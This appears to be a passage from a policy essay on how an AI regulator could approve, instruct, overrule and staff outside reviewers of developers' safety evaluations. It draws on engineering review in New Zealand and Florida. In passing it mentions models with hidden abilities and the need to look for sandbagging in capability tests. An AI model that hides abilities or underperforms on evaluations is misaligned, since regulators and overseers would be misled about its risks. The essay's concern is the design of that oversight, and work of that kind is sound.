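Choosing a reviewer takes the least expertise. Auckland Council approves the individual engineer who will review a C/VM2 design, usually while the council and the designer are agreeing the brief. An official can check an engineer's qualifications, past work and ties to the designer without being able to do the review. An AI regulator could approve reviewers in the same way, and could also test candidates by asking them to find an ability hidden in a model. Preparing that test and keeping it secret takes skilled people, but a few could do it for all the candidates.

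Instructions are harder to write, because the writer has to know where the weak points are likely to be. The Florida bridge reviewer skipped the joints, which the state's manual had not named. For the virus test, the writer would need to ask the reviewer to try raising the score with better tools, look for sandbagging and examine why the developer set the pass mark at 50. An official with no experience of testing could copy these questions from the last review but would miss whatever was new about this model.

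Overruling a reviewer takes nearly as much knowledge as doing the review. Suppose the outside reviewer accepts the developer's score of 36, but one of the regulator's own specialists suspects that a better team could get 70. The regulator needs somebody who can explain the suspicion, and preferably test it. It also needs enough confidence to disagree when a reviewer rejects a sound safety case because it departs from the usual method. New Zealand's councils had the legal right to reject the unit's advice in such cases, but many lacked the knowledge to exercise that right.

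The regulator would not need many specialists. Forty outside reviewers, each spending six months on a review, would complete 80 reviews a year, enough for ten developers. Writing the scope and reading the result of each review would take a specialist inside the regulator two weeks, or about three and a half people's time across all 80. Repeating one review in ten from scratch would take another four people. Eight specialists, two for each of the four kinds of risk on the European list, could just about manage it.

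The staff who repeat reviews would have to be very good, and the regulator could not cope with losing two at once. They would also need managers who let them spend six months repeating a review that was probably fine. A government short of money is likely to cut this work first, because the reviews will keep arriving and nobody outside will notice that the checking has stopped. Illinois, which will require yearly audits from 2028, will need a few such people before the first reports come in.
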